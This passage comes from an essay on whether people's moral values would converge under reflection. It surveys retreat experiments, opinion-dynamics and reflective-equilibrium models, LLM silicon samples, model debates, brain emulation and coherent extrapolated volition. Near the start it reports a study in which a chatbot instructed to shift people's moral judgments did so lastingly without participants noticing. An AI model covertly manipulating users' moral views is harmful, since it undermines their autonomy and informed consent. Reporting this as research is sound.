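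How long agreement lasts does not reliably separate these causes, even though agreement based on reasons ought to last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which five-minute conversations with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgments had effects that lasted two weeks. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, so asking them whether they had been influenced would not have helped. The deliberative polls show that agreement can fade even when people have heard balanced arguments.

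Separate groups are a better test only if the researcher chooses their members carefully. Suppose opinions on a question have a standard deviation of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and researchers divide people at random into groups of 12. The groups will start with similar averages. If everyone then adopts the average opinion of their own group, the standard deviation across all participants will fall to about 0.7 (2.5/√12). The groups will seem to have reached the same conclusion independently, even though nobody has considered any arguments.

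To test whether conformity within groups explains a convergence in views, researchers could form some groups with an average starting rating of 3 and others with an average of 7. If members only move toward their own group's average, the groups will still be about 4 points apart at the end. If the groups finish at 5.5 and 6.5, three quarters of the gap has closed, and conformity within groups cannot explain that.

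### Gloor's reflection retreats

Lukas Gloor, who has written about moral reflection and scepticism about moral realism, has proposed studying these questions at retreats. He doubts that a person's "true values" are anything more than the values they would fairly reliably reach by reflecting in the way they most endorse. On this view, if the same person would reach different values on different attempts, their true values are not fully defined. The ideal test would be to have one person reflect many times from the same starting point, which is impossible without copies of the person.

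Gloor suggests studying how people form moral convictions and how they choose to reflect. Organisers would survey participants in detail before a retreat and state their hypotheses in advance. They would then check whether people whose answers clustered together in the first survey also ended up with similar views. He mentions holding such retreats within effective altruism, a movement trying to do as much good as possible, or outside it.

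Stating the hypotheses first matters because a detailed survey produces hundreds of correlations, and some will look strong by chance. Organisers could use one retreat to find patterns and a second, with new participants, to test them. If the initial survey predicts people's final views, reflection mostly develops outlooks they already had, as Stich expects. If people from different clusters reach similar views, that is evidence of convergence.

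The proposal is only a sketch, but the studies above suggest how to turn it into a workable experiment.

1. Survey participants twice before the retreat, a month apart, to learn how much their answers vary without any reflection. Ask about factual beliefs and trade-offs as well as verdicts, as with Nadia and Tom.
2. Form groups with different starting averages and prevent contact between them until the study is over.
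3. Assign the groups to different methods at random. Some could debate, some could read and write alone, and some could meet people whom the issue affects. Different teams, with different moral views, should write the reading material.
4. Have a control group spend the same number of hours on an unrelated subject, such as local history.
5. Repeat the survey in private at the end, after a month and after a year. Ask people to give the best argument against their own view, and test their stated reasons with new cases.

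The possible causes of agreement then predict different results.

| Cause of agreement | Groups with different starting points | Different methods and materials | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Finish close together | Lead to similar views | No change |
| Conformity | Finish about as far apart as they began | No agreement among people who reflect alone | No change |
| Persuasion | Finish close together if they had the same material | Lead to different views | No change |
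| Fatigue | Drift towards easy or moderate answers | Have more effect the more tiring they are | Drifts in the same way |

When a study compares starting points, each group, rather than each person, counts as an independent case, for much the same reason as in Galton's problem. If the final averages of groups with the same starting point have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, a study with ten groups from each of two starting points could estimate the gap between their average final positions to within about 0.6 points. With 12 people per group, that requires 240 participants for one method, not counting the control group. Testing three methods equally precisely would require 720.

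Volunteers for a retreat are likely to be unusually open to changing their minds, so organisers should compare them with people who declined. The organisers would also need to run the study in several countries, because participants from one culture could converge on its shared assumptions whatever method the study used.

A failure to converge would be hard to interpret because a few weeks is little time to rebuild a moral outlook, even if it is a long time to spend on one moral question. Moorhouse and MacAskill's two walkers would still be near their starting point. Organisers could invite the same people back every year to see whether the gaps between their views keep shrinking, level off or grow. They could also pair people who gave nearly identical answers at the start and assign the two members of each pair to different methods. If the pairs regularly ended up far apart, that would suggest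 that a person's reflective values depend on the method, although the two people may have differed from the start in ways the survey missed.

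## Simulating respondents and moral reflection on a computer

A retreat that tested three methods of reflection would need more than 700 people, and the same people couldn't go through it twice from the same starting point. A computer can repeat a simulated discussion thousands of times, changing one detail each time. But simulated people need a rule for changing their minds, whether a programmer writes it or a language model supplies it, and that rule may determine whether they converge.

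### Models of opinion change

In one well-known model, people take notice only of opinions close to their own. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, represent each person's opinion as a number. In every round, each person moves to the average of all the opinions, including their own, that lie within a distance *e* of theirs:

*xᵢ*(*t* + 1) = average of *xⱼ*(*t*) over every person *j* for whom |*xᵢ*(*t*) − *xⱼ*(*t*)| ≤ *e*.

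Suppose five people rate how acceptable assisted dying is, and their ratings are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.

| Round | Opinions if *e* = 0.25 | Opinions if *e* = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0.20, 0.40, 0.80, 1 | 0, 0.20, 0.40, 0.80, 1 |
| 1 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.35, 0.73, 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.37, 0.66, 0.82 |
| 3 | No further change | 0.38, 0.38, 0.47, 0.47, 0.62 |
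| 4 | No further change | 0.46, 0.46, 0.46, 0.46, 0.46 |

The same five people end up in two camps or in complete agreement, depending on *e*. If *e* is below 0.4, the people at 0.4 and 0.8 ignore each other from the start. Nobody listens to anyone across that gap, so it can never close. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that opinions in this model generally fragment when *e* is below a critical value. We can't tell from the model alone which value of *e* fits people who argue about assisted dying.

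Other assumptions matter just as much. Hegselmann and Krause describe a variant in which some people always give some weight to their initial opinion. Such a group will generally reach consensus only if those people agreed from the beginning. In another example, one person never changes her mind and a second person moves towards her in each round *t*, starting in round 2. If he gives her opinion a weight of 1/*t*, he eventually agrees with her, even though the weight keeps shrinking. If the weight is 1/*t*², he closes only half the gap between them.

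Simulated groups can also agree because they know too little. Stein, Romeijn and Mäs (2025), in *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?*, modelled groups whose members have conflicting interests and limited information, and found that they can reach a consensus that complete information would have prevented. In the model, "advocates" argued for whatever they thought would benefit them, while "diplomats" argued more politely. Diplomats were more likely to agree if they started with an accurate idea of their own interests. If that idea was inaccurate, advocates converged and diplomats did not.

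Researchers can try to let survey data choose between the assumptions. Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, fitted four models, including Hegselmann and Krause's, to several years of the European Social Survey. They then used each later wave to predict the next one, and compared the errors with those of a rule that predicts no change at all:

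*V* = 1 − (model's error) / (error from predicting no change).

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does only as well as predicting no change scores 0. If opinions shift by 0.10 between two waves and the model's prediction is off by 0.12, the score is −0.2.

All four models failed to predict the later waves. An automated search for the settings that best fitted the earlier years mostly found ones that "froze" the simulation, so that hardly anyone changed their mind. In Hegselmann and Krause's model, this happens when *e* is close to zero.

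A correct model can still fail this test. Moor-Smith and Carpentras also generated artificial data with each model. When opinions in these data hardly changed, the model that had generated them could predict them less accurately than the no-change rule, because chance affected each run. But Hegselmann and Krause's model involves very little chance and needed only a tiny amount of change to beat the no-change rule, so chance is a poor explanation for its failure on real data.

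Even a successful model of this kind would only describe convergence over time. Its simulated people move towards their neighbours' opinions with or without good reasons, which is the kind of conformity the deliberation studies had to rule out.

### Formal models of reflective equilibrium

In 2021 the philosophers Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun published a formal model of reflective equilibrium in which simulated people respond to reasons. Each simulated person starts with some judgments and knows which sentences follow from which others. The person chooses a theory to fit the judgments, revises the judgments to fit the theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The process always stops, according to DebateLab@KIT's *computational philosophy projects*, a page from Betz's research group.

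At each step, the person tries to increase a score:

*Z* = α_A × *A* + α_S × *S* + α_F × *F*.

- *A* (account) is how well the person's judgments match what the theory implies.
- *S* (systematicity) is higher for a theory that implies many things from few principles.
- *F* (faithfulness) is how close the current judgments are to the ones the person started with.

The three weights add up to 1, and *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel, 2023) gives an example with weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. The simulated person starts out believing that a judge must not frame an innocent person and have her executed to save five hostages, that a bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five, and that nobody may push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. The principle that you must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone implies the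 first and last judgments but contradicts the second. The simulated person adopts the principle and decides that diverting the trolley is wrong. Someone who gave more weight to faithfulness might have kept the original judgment and looked for a different principle.

Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences, with two random starting points for each set, to find out how often different people would reach the same view. He counted only complete equilibria, in which the theory implies all of the person's judgments and nothing else, and no other combination of theory and judgments scores higher. About half of the 26,000 starting points led to at least one complete equilibrium, and 23 per cent of those led to more than one, because the program breaks ties at random. One person could therefore reach different values on different attempts, as Gloor suspects.

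In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one complete equilibrium. The two people reached the same equilibrium in 648 of these pairs, or 27 per cent.

The others often moved closer without reaching the same position. Freivogel calls two sets of judgments compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction. Only 7 per cent of pairs were compatible at the start and 31 per cent at the end, though on average the judgments themselves became only slightly more similar. He also tried every possible starting point for 30 sets of arguments. In a typical set, 870 starting points led to complete equilibria, but only 22 of these equilibria were different. Reflection therefore ruled out most combinations of views but did not settle any individual question, because for every sentence in every set, one equilibrium included it and another included its negation.

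These percentages depend on the weights. When Freivogel gave more weight to systematicity, more of the final pairs were compatible. A researcher can therefore increase convergence by assuming that people care more about having a simple theory. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that there is a neutral way to decide how much people should care about this. Researchers can also vary the program. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* compares the original with three variants and concludes that the choice between them has to depend on the context.

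*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) uses a different model and finds much less convergence. Its simulated people consider one case at a time. Each has a rule, which consists of a typical case and a limit on how much other cases can differ from it and still fall under the rule. When a person's intuition about a new case conflicts with their rule, they can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, or change either the typical case or the limit.

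Ten simulated people who started with different rules usually finished with close to ten different rules. Starting with the same rule helped, but they still tended to diverge, especially if they had many intuitions. Baumgaertner and Lassiter found good convergence only when the simulated people also considered the cases in the same order, resolved conflicts in the same way, had equally many intuitions and agreed on which features mattered most.

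More intuitions lead to more disagreement in this model because every conflict is a point at which two people can make different choices. If they have a 90 per cent chance of making the same choice each time, the chance that they always do is 35 per cent after 10 conflicts and 0.5 per cent after 50. This is roughly how reflection could be a random walk, although different choices can still lead to the same rule.

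The two models give different results partly because they measure agreement differently. Baumgaertner and Lassiter count two rules as different if they differ in even one feature, so ten different rules could all be quite similar. Freivogel's simulated people also have more in common, since both members of a pair know the same arguments and use the same weights. Neither model simulates people talking to each other.

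Neither contains any human values. The judgments and arguments in Freivogel's simulations are random, and people's real starting points may be much more alike or much harder to reconcile. Using people's real judgments and arguments would be difficult, because a realistic problem can involve more than a hundred sentences. A person can accept, reject or have no view on each, which gives over 3¹⁰⁰ possible positions, far too many for the program to search.

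### How researchers make and test silicon samples

Language models offer a way to simulate people without writing the rules by hand. To make a silicon sample, researchers usually follow three steps.

1. They take the characteristics of someone who answered a real survey and turn them into a short description, such as "I am a 52-year-old woman living in Portugal".
2. They instruct a language model to answer a question from the survey as that person would.
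3. They repeat this for many people and questions, then compare the results with the real answers.

The same kind of model can be used to fake survey responses, but here the researchers know that the answers are artificial. Early results were encouraging. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and her colleagues reported that GPT-3 reproduced many of the relationships between Americans' characteristics and their political opinions.

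A silicon sample can get the percentages for every question right even if none of its simulated respondents resembles a real person. Suppose half of a population approves of abortion and half approves of euthanasia. If the same people approve of both, the population consists of two camps, and two people picked at random have a 50 per cent chance of disagreeing about both issues. A simulation that assigns the two answers independently would still show an even split on each question, but it would miss the two camps, and the chance of disagreeing about both issues would be only 25 per cent.

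Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, looked for this problem in two surveys of Americans. They used 100 questions from each survey and measured how far each real person's full set of answers was from the most similar simulated person's. Their score is the distance that 95 per cent of people fell within, divided by the corresponding distance between real people. A score of 1 means the silicon sample is as close to the real people as another human sample would be, and higher scores are worse.

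| Source of the answers | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| The same models, adjusted to give the right percentages for each question | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |
| Random answers with the right percentages for each question | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| A statistical model that also includes the links between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

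All six models did worse than random answers drawn to match the real percentages. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the random answers and the statistical model were based on the same people that Kumagae and Kaneko tested them against. Some stronger models and more elaborate prompts came close to the random answers or beat them, but none beat the statistical model. Some models produced too many typical respondents, and others produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent.

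### Assumptions about countries

Studies of convergence often compare countries, so it matters where the differences between a model's simulated countries come from. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, used two small open models to simulate respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries. When the descriptions of respondents contained only age, birth year and gender, the simulated national averages were unrelated to the real ones (typical correlation −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52. Adding education, income, politics and other details did not consistently improve the results.

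The models could hardly predict individual answers. They apparently predicted much the same answer for everyone from a given country, regardless of the other details given about the person. A model that gives every Pole roughly the typical Polish answer will understate disagreement within Poland and miss whatever devout Poles have in common with devout Italians.

Most of the questions gave a numerical scale without saying what the two ends meant, and on some of these the models ranked the countries backwards. Labelling the ends corrected this. Wang also estimated each country's average from the real averages of its neighbours, without using a language model. This gave more accurate averages than any of the simulations and ranked the countries about as well.

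Both models were small and fairly old, so newer ones may do better. But larger studies also find uneven results. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real answers to the World Values Survey for 2,420 groups in 59 countries. Accuracy was higher for richer and more technologically advanced countries. Prompts in the local language generally improved accuracy, though not for every model, and higher average accuracy did not always mean more equal accuracy across countries.

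A model that simulates some populations more accurately than others can create a false appearance of convergence or hide real convergence. Suppose the real average on some question is 0.8 in a rich country and 0.3 in a poor one. If a model gets the rich country right but places the poor one halfway between the two, the simulated gap will be 0.25 instead of 0.5. Errors in this direction are plausible, since several earlier studies cited by Wang found that models' answers are closest to those of Western and English-speaking populations.

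### Simulating particular people from interviews

Joon Sung Park and his colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans at length and had language models use each transcript to simulate that person, because a few demographic facts are weak evidence of anyone's moral views. They compared each simulation's survey answers with the person's own. People do not always answer the same way twice, so the researchers repeated the questions two weeks later and used people's consistency as a benchmark. If people repeat 80 per cent of their answers and the simulation matches 68 per cent, its score is 68/80, or 85 per cent.

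Wang reports that simulations based on interviews or earlier survey answers scored 82 to 86 per cent. Their accuracy also varied less between racial and ideological groups than that of simulations based only on demographics. They provide much better evidence about individuals than an ordinary silicon sample does. But according to Kumagae and Kaneko, Park and his colleagues recognised that simulations could predict a person's answers well and still misrepresent how attitudes correlate across the sample.

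High accuracy is also easy on questions on which nearly everyone agrees. If 90 per cent of people think something is wrong, a program that always answers "wrong" will be right 90 per cent of the time and will never identify a dissenter. Researchers studying convergence need to know how well the simulation predicts the answers of the other 10 per cent.

The two-week benchmark tests whether a simulation can reproduce what people think now. Someone who has read a woman's interview transcript may be able to guess her view of euthanasia but have no idea how she would respond to a good objection. The benchmark would not distinguish a simulation that could predict her response from one that could not.

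### Errors about motives

Simulated respondents can reach the same moral verdict as people but explain it differently. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used a story about a doctor who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. In an earlier study, five models had ranked the doctor's moral character in the same order as people did, depending on whether he told anyone and whom he told. But the models attributed better motives to him than people did.

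In the new study, Gemma 4 12B rated a doctor who reported the fraud as more concerned for others than people did, by 0.87 to 1.16 points on a six-point scale, and as less self-interested and less eager to harm his colleague. Four Claude models erred in the same directions. When people explained a similar story in their own words, 8.5 to 16.3 per cent mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. Gemma mentioned such a wish in at most 1 per cent of its answers, but in 55 to 93 per cent when the man in the story had a grudge.

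Wu and Shi also used simple classifiers to estimate how strongly Gemma's internal activity represented each motive. For malicious and selfish motives, these estimates matched the ratings, so Gemma apparently did not represent these motives more strongly than its ratings indicated. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were higher than the estimates.

This matters for research on moral disagreement because self-interest is one of the main defusing explanations. If models make the same error in other settings, simulated people will rarely accuse their opponents of acting out of self-interest, even where real people would. Researchers who use a language model to sort written explanations could have a similar problem.

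### False convergence

Making simulated people too similar is especially harmful here, because the error can be mistaken for the convergence that researchers are looking for. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, used GPT-5.4 to simulate each of 2,012 Singaporeans 30 times. The questions included 19 about whether certain behaviours are justifiable. The simulated averages were moderately accurate, but the answers varied too little, and answers to different questions were not related to each other as the real ones were.

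Models can also understate differences between cultures. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper 2026), people in 14 countries read summaries of the same 14 novels in their own languages and wrote down the moral of each story. Language models did the same task. People often preferred the models' morals, but these varied much less between languages and expressed a narrower range of values. The differences between human morals were also small. Two people's morals for the same story scored 0.42 for similarity if they wrote in different languages and only 0.011 more if they wrote in the same one. Wu and Piper replaced about 12 per cent of the human morals because these looked AI-written. This could have exaggerated the contrast between people and models, but the findings did not change when they included the replaced morals.

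Suppose a researcher surveys 1,000 people about euthanasia on a scale from 0 to 10 and finds a standard deviation of 2.5. The researcher then uses a language model to simulate the same people's answers after a year of reflection, and the standard deviation falls to 1.5. If the model's answers for the same people before any reflection also have a standard deviation of 1.5, the simulated year did not reduce the spread of their views, even though the drop from 2.5 looks like strong convergence.

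Simulating both dates avoids that mistake, but the longer a model reasons on someone's behalf, the more the result may reflect how the model itself reasons. The simulated people would then actually become more alike during the simulated year, but only because the same model reasons for all of them. Simulations from one model are therefore not independent cases, much as neighbouring societies are not in Galton's problem. Researchers can test for this by repeating the exercise with different models. If the same people reach a different consensus with each model, the consensus comes from the models.

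### Debates between language models

Some researchers have language models discuss moral questions with one another, so that they can change the rules of discussion and keep everything else the same. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash 1,000 everyday disputes from an online forum whose members judge who was at fault. In one format, the models answered at the same time, saw each other's verdicts and explanations, and answered again, for up to four rounds. In the other, they took turns.

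When GPT-4.1 and Gemini answered simultaneously, they agreed at once on 54 per cent of the disputes and later on another 29 per cent. The later agreement may be poor evidence that argument produces agreement, because nearly all of it came from Gemini changing its verdict. Gemini did so in 41 per cent of the disputes, while GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only six of the 1,000. When the models took turns, both conformed strongly to earlier verdicts, and the order of speaking affected the outcome. How much a model seemed to conform could therefore depend on the format.

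Copies of the same model can change their moral judgments after discussing a dilemma with each other. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had six models judge dilemmas alone and in groups of two or three copies. After six rounds of discussion, the models rated direct harm to one person for the sake of several others as more acceptable. Across all six models, discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8 in these dilemmas. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect.

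Human groups shift in the same direction as the language models, but for different reasons. An earlier study with the CNI model had found that people in groups become more sensitive to consequences. In the language models, Keshmirian and colleagues found either less sensitivity to moral norms or more impartiality between strangers and friends. A simulation that reproduces the direction of a change but not the reasons for it may give wrong predictions for other dilemmas.

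Assigning different values to simulated participants does not guarantee that they will disagree. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) covers 120 simulated policy discussions and reports that participants tended to choose the same option whatever values the researchers had assigned them. Using a different model for each set of values reduced this tendency. In a scenario about child welfare, the concentration of first choices on one option fell from 71 to 46 per cent. This is direct evidence that part of the original consensus came from using one model for everyone.

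### What a simulation would have to predict

A simulation can support a claim about convergence under reflection only if it predicts how real people change when they reflect. Deliberative polls and reflection retreats could supply the data to test this. Before a poll or retreat starts, researchers could interview the participants, simulate each of them going through it, and lodge the predictions with a third party.

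1. The people and, ideally, the moral questions should be new. Researchers should not have used them to adjust the simulation, and the results should not have been available when developers trained the model.
2. The simulation should predict individual answers, and should do so better than simple methods such as guessing the most common answer.
3. The simulated answers should vary as much as the real ones, both within and between groups, and should go together in the same way.
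4. The simulation should predict who changes their mind, in which direction and by how much.

A simulation could pass some of these tests and still be useless. In a small example, four people rate euthanasia before and after a month of reflection. One simulation predicts that nobody's rating will change, and another predicts that everyone will agree.

| Person | Real rating before | Real rating after | Simulation with no change | Simulation with full agreement |
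|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amal | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Bea | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Carl | 6 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Dina | 8 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Both simulations predict the average perfectly, and both are wrong about individuals by 2 points on average. The first gets the spread right but fails to predict any of the changes. The second predicts complete convergence among people who disagree as much as before, an error that checking the spread would reveal. Both would score 0 on Moor-Smith and Carpentras's measure if it were applied to individuals.

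A simulation that predicts each person's answers as accurately as possible can understate how much people differ. If the information it uses explains 20 per cent of the variation in people's answers, its best predictions will have a standard deviation only 45 per cent as large as the real one (√0.2), because most of them will be close to the average. The predictions would therefore greatly exaggerate agreement. Researchers can avoid this by having the simulation give a probability for each possible answer and then drawing answers at random from those probabilities. This makes the individual predictions less accurate, but the spread will be right if the probabilities are.

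Researchers would also need to account for changes unrelated to reflection. The repeated survey and the control group in the proposed retreat experiment would measure these changes.

A simulation that predicted the effects of a weekend of moral reflection might still fail to predict those of ten years. Errors too small to notice in the first few days could accumulate, and people might encounter kinds of argument that never came up in the test. Researchers could begin to check this by following the same participants and comparing the simulation's accuracy after a day, a month and a year. If its accuracy fell steeply over that time, they would have little reason to trust its predictions for a decade.

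## Emulating individual people to test convergence

A language model simulates someone's moral reflection by predicting how that person would reason. An emulation would be a computer copy of an individual's brain, detailed enough to think and choose as that person would. It would carry out the reasoning itself, but nobody can emulate a human being yet. Max Schons, who led a recent review of brain emulation, says in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) that language models imitate some human behaviour with a different architecture, while an emulation would reproduce the architecture that causes the behaviour.

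The main advantage of emulation over every other method would be repetition. Researchers could save the state of a person's emulation before it begins to think about assisted dying, run it from that point a hundred times with different books and conversations, and compare the conclusions. Gloor thought this test ideal but impossible without copies. Moorhouse and MacAskill, writing for Forethought, expect that advanced AI will eventually let each person run billions of such processes, each covering millions of years of reflection.

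### Coherent extrapolated volition

The question of convergence became more pressing when Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a future AI far more capable than people should act on what humanity would want under better conditions. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly thinks the diamond is in it. He would ask for box B if he knew the diamond was there. Yudkowsky extends this idea to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together".

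The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, while people might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI would prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave pizza toppings alone. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely. He also tentatively proposed that the AI should need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it.

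The AI would use any model good enough to estimate what a person would think after learning new facts, reflecting for a year or growing up for another fifty years, so the proposal doesn't require a full emulation of anyone. The AI might predict that about 80 per cent of humanity would accept some claim even if it couldn't predict any one person's answer.

Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong when someone extrapolates a person's wishes.

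- Spread: the result is unpredictable, so the person might end up wanting any of several things.
- Muddle: the person's wishes contradict each other. For example, they would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't.
- Distance: the result is hard to explain to the person as they are now.

### Dividing the variance

Repeated runs of an emulation would measure spread directly. Suppose researchers put emulations of many people through several idealisation procedures, many times each, and record every copy's final rating of assisted dying from 0 to 10. If each combination of person and procedure has the same number of runs, the variance of the ratings (their average squared distance from the overall average) divides exactly into four parts:

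total = people + procedures + combinations + runs.

The "people" part is large if people differ in their average ratings. The "procedures" part is large if, for example, debate makes everyone more permissive than solitary study does. The "combinations" part is large if debate makes some people more permissive and others less so. The "runs" part is large if the same person reaches different ratings under the same procedure.

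With one procedure, two people and three runs each, the results could look like this:

| A's runs | B's runs | Variance between people | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 | 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 5.9, 6.0, 6.1 | 4.00 | 0.01 |
| 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 | 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

In the top row, neither A nor B has a settled value, but both average 4, so a researcher who compared only averages would report perfect convergence. If each had reflected only once, as real people do, they would have disagreed in eight of the nine possible pairings, and an observer could have mistaken this chance disagreement for a difference in basic values. In the middle row, A and B each reach a consistent view, but their views are far apart. That would be good evidence of radical disagreement if the procedure was about as good as people could hope for. Only the bottom row shows settled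 values that agree.

Three runs per person would be too few in practice. If one person's runs have a standard deviation of 2, the average of three runs has a standard deviation of about 1.2, compared with 0.2 for the average of 100 runs. More runs can't make up for too few people, because a thousand copies of each of ten people are still a sample of ten people.

The variance also depends on what the researchers change between runs. If the software contains no randomness, copies that start in the same state and have the same experiences will always reach the same conclusion. Changing the weather or the order of the reading would show whether the outcome depends on things the person considers irrelevant. If random influences keep pushing the copies apart, as in the random-walk picture of reflection, the variance will grow with the length of the run.

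Using only one procedure can mislead as well. In the next table, each number is the average of many nearly identical runs.

| What determines the outcome | A alone | A in debate | B alone | B in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (full convergence) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The person | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| The procedure | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| The combination | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 |

If the procedure determines the outcome, A and B always agree with each other, on 3 after thinking alone and on 7 after debating. If the outcome depends on the combination of person and procedure, A and B can never agree even though each person averages 5 across the two procedures and each procedure averages 5 across the two people.

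Ratings can also be too coarse to reveal a disagreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that two people who became classical utilitarians could still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently.

### Carlsmith's objections

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith criticises the view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. He argues that no idealisation procedure is privileged. Even giving people full information doesn't determine how they should weigh one value against another, and people who learn the same things in a different order may end up with different values. Requiring calm, empathy or a vivid imagination already favours some values over others.

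Letting people choose their own procedure doesn't solve this problem, because they may be torn between several or choose one that protects their current mistakes. Letting their idealised selves choose is circular. It also rules out very few procedures, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could approve of the brainwashing.

Even correcting factual beliefs requires researchers to take sides on disputed questions. Muehlhauser and Helm, in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, suggest that a man who wants to worship Jesus and another who wants to worship Allah might converge after learning that neither exists. A Christian or Muslim researcher would teach the two men something different.

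Carlsmith also objects that insight and manipulation are hard to tell apart. He imagines a novel that contains no false statements but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist might call it brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards would think it had shown them a better way to live. One possible test for manipulation is whether the same technique could have persuaded the person of anything. But people who love their home town would have loved a different one if they had grown up there, and few regard this attachment as manipulation. The test might also miss manipulation that works only for one particular message.

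Effective manipulation is a serious problem for the variance test because it would look exactly like convergence. Carlsmith describes machines so blissful that everyone who uses them comes to regard time in them as the highest good. If a procedure included these machines, every person could end up with the same values in every run.

Carlsmith also doubts that people should defer to their idealised selves. A being with full information might need a brain the size of a galaxy. He imagines that a fully informed version of himself wants to fill the world with patterns of light, for a purpose he can't understand, and asks whether he should prefer this to a world of happy puppies. We wouldn't decide how to treat an ant by asking what it would want if it had a godlike intellect. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect many people to reject what their reflective selves recommend, and compare explaining those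 recommendations to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

This last objection is about whether people should accept the result, so it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether people's values would converge. The other two still apply, because researchers can't identify convergence under reflection without deciding what counts as careful reasoning.

### Looking for results common to many procedures

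One reply is to use many procedures and trust only the results they have in common. Carlsmith accepts that this could work to some extent. He thinks none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would want to torture cats, even if they disagreed about much else. Yudkowsky also considered surveying many starting procedures. He didn't know whether they would all lead to the same outcome, and was willing to accept several different outcomes if each was good.

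Deciding which procedures to include is difficult. Five similar ones would make the variance between procedures look small, while a single absurd one, such as a blow to the head, could leave no result common to all of them. Researchers could ask people with opposing moral views to nominate procedures, then report how leaving out each one changes the results. This would show which findings depend on the choice of procedures, although the choice would still not be neutral.

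Researchers would also need to limit how many extrapolation methods they try. Arbital suggests that if people's wishes failed to cohere anywhere, the method of extrapolating them was probably badly chosen. That is reasonable advice for someone designing an AI, but a researcher who discards every method that fails to produce convergence will eventually find one that produces it by chance. Yudkowsky thought programmers should get about three tries, and that looking through sixteen solutions for one they liked would be gerrymandering.

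Another proposal is to let the copies vote. David Sobel argued in 1994 that an idealised adviser would speak with too many voices, because a person's idealised judgments would change over time. He also doubted that one adviser could compare all the lives open to a person, since some lives can only be judged by living them. An adviser who lived each in turn, with amnesia in between, might go mad when the memories returned. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, the pseudonymous blogger crazy88 and a co-author reply that copies could live different lives and then vote and trade as a parliament, which would make the amnesia unnecessary. They admit that no member would have experienced every life, and that most members of a randomly chosen parliament might be mad.

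Voting helps someone who needs a decision, but it can hide the disagreement that a study of convergence is trying to measure. If 51 of A's 100 copies favour assisted dying and 49 oppose it, the parliament can return a clear verdict even though A has no settled value, so researchers would have to publish the votes as well as the verdict. Disagreement between different people's idealised selves raises the same problem, and *Aggregating moral preferences* (Adler, 2016) discusses how to combine their rankings.

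Emulation could also help test whether reflection leads to conclusions the starting person would find alien. Researchers could keep fresh copies of that person and ask a copy that had finished reflecting to explain its view to them. If most fresh copies agreed within a day, Yudkowsky would call the distance between the starting person and the final view short. If they needed years of education first, it would be medium, and if they never understood, it would be long. A manipulative argument might also persuade the fresh copies, so some of them should hear an equally skilled case for the opposite view.

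### Checking that a copy is faithful

To test a copy, researchers could run it many times and check whether the original person's conclusion is typical of those runs. This is better than checking whether a single run reaches the same conclusion as the original. The copy and the original would have different experiences from the moment of copying, and even perfect copies can end up far apart, as A's did in the first table.

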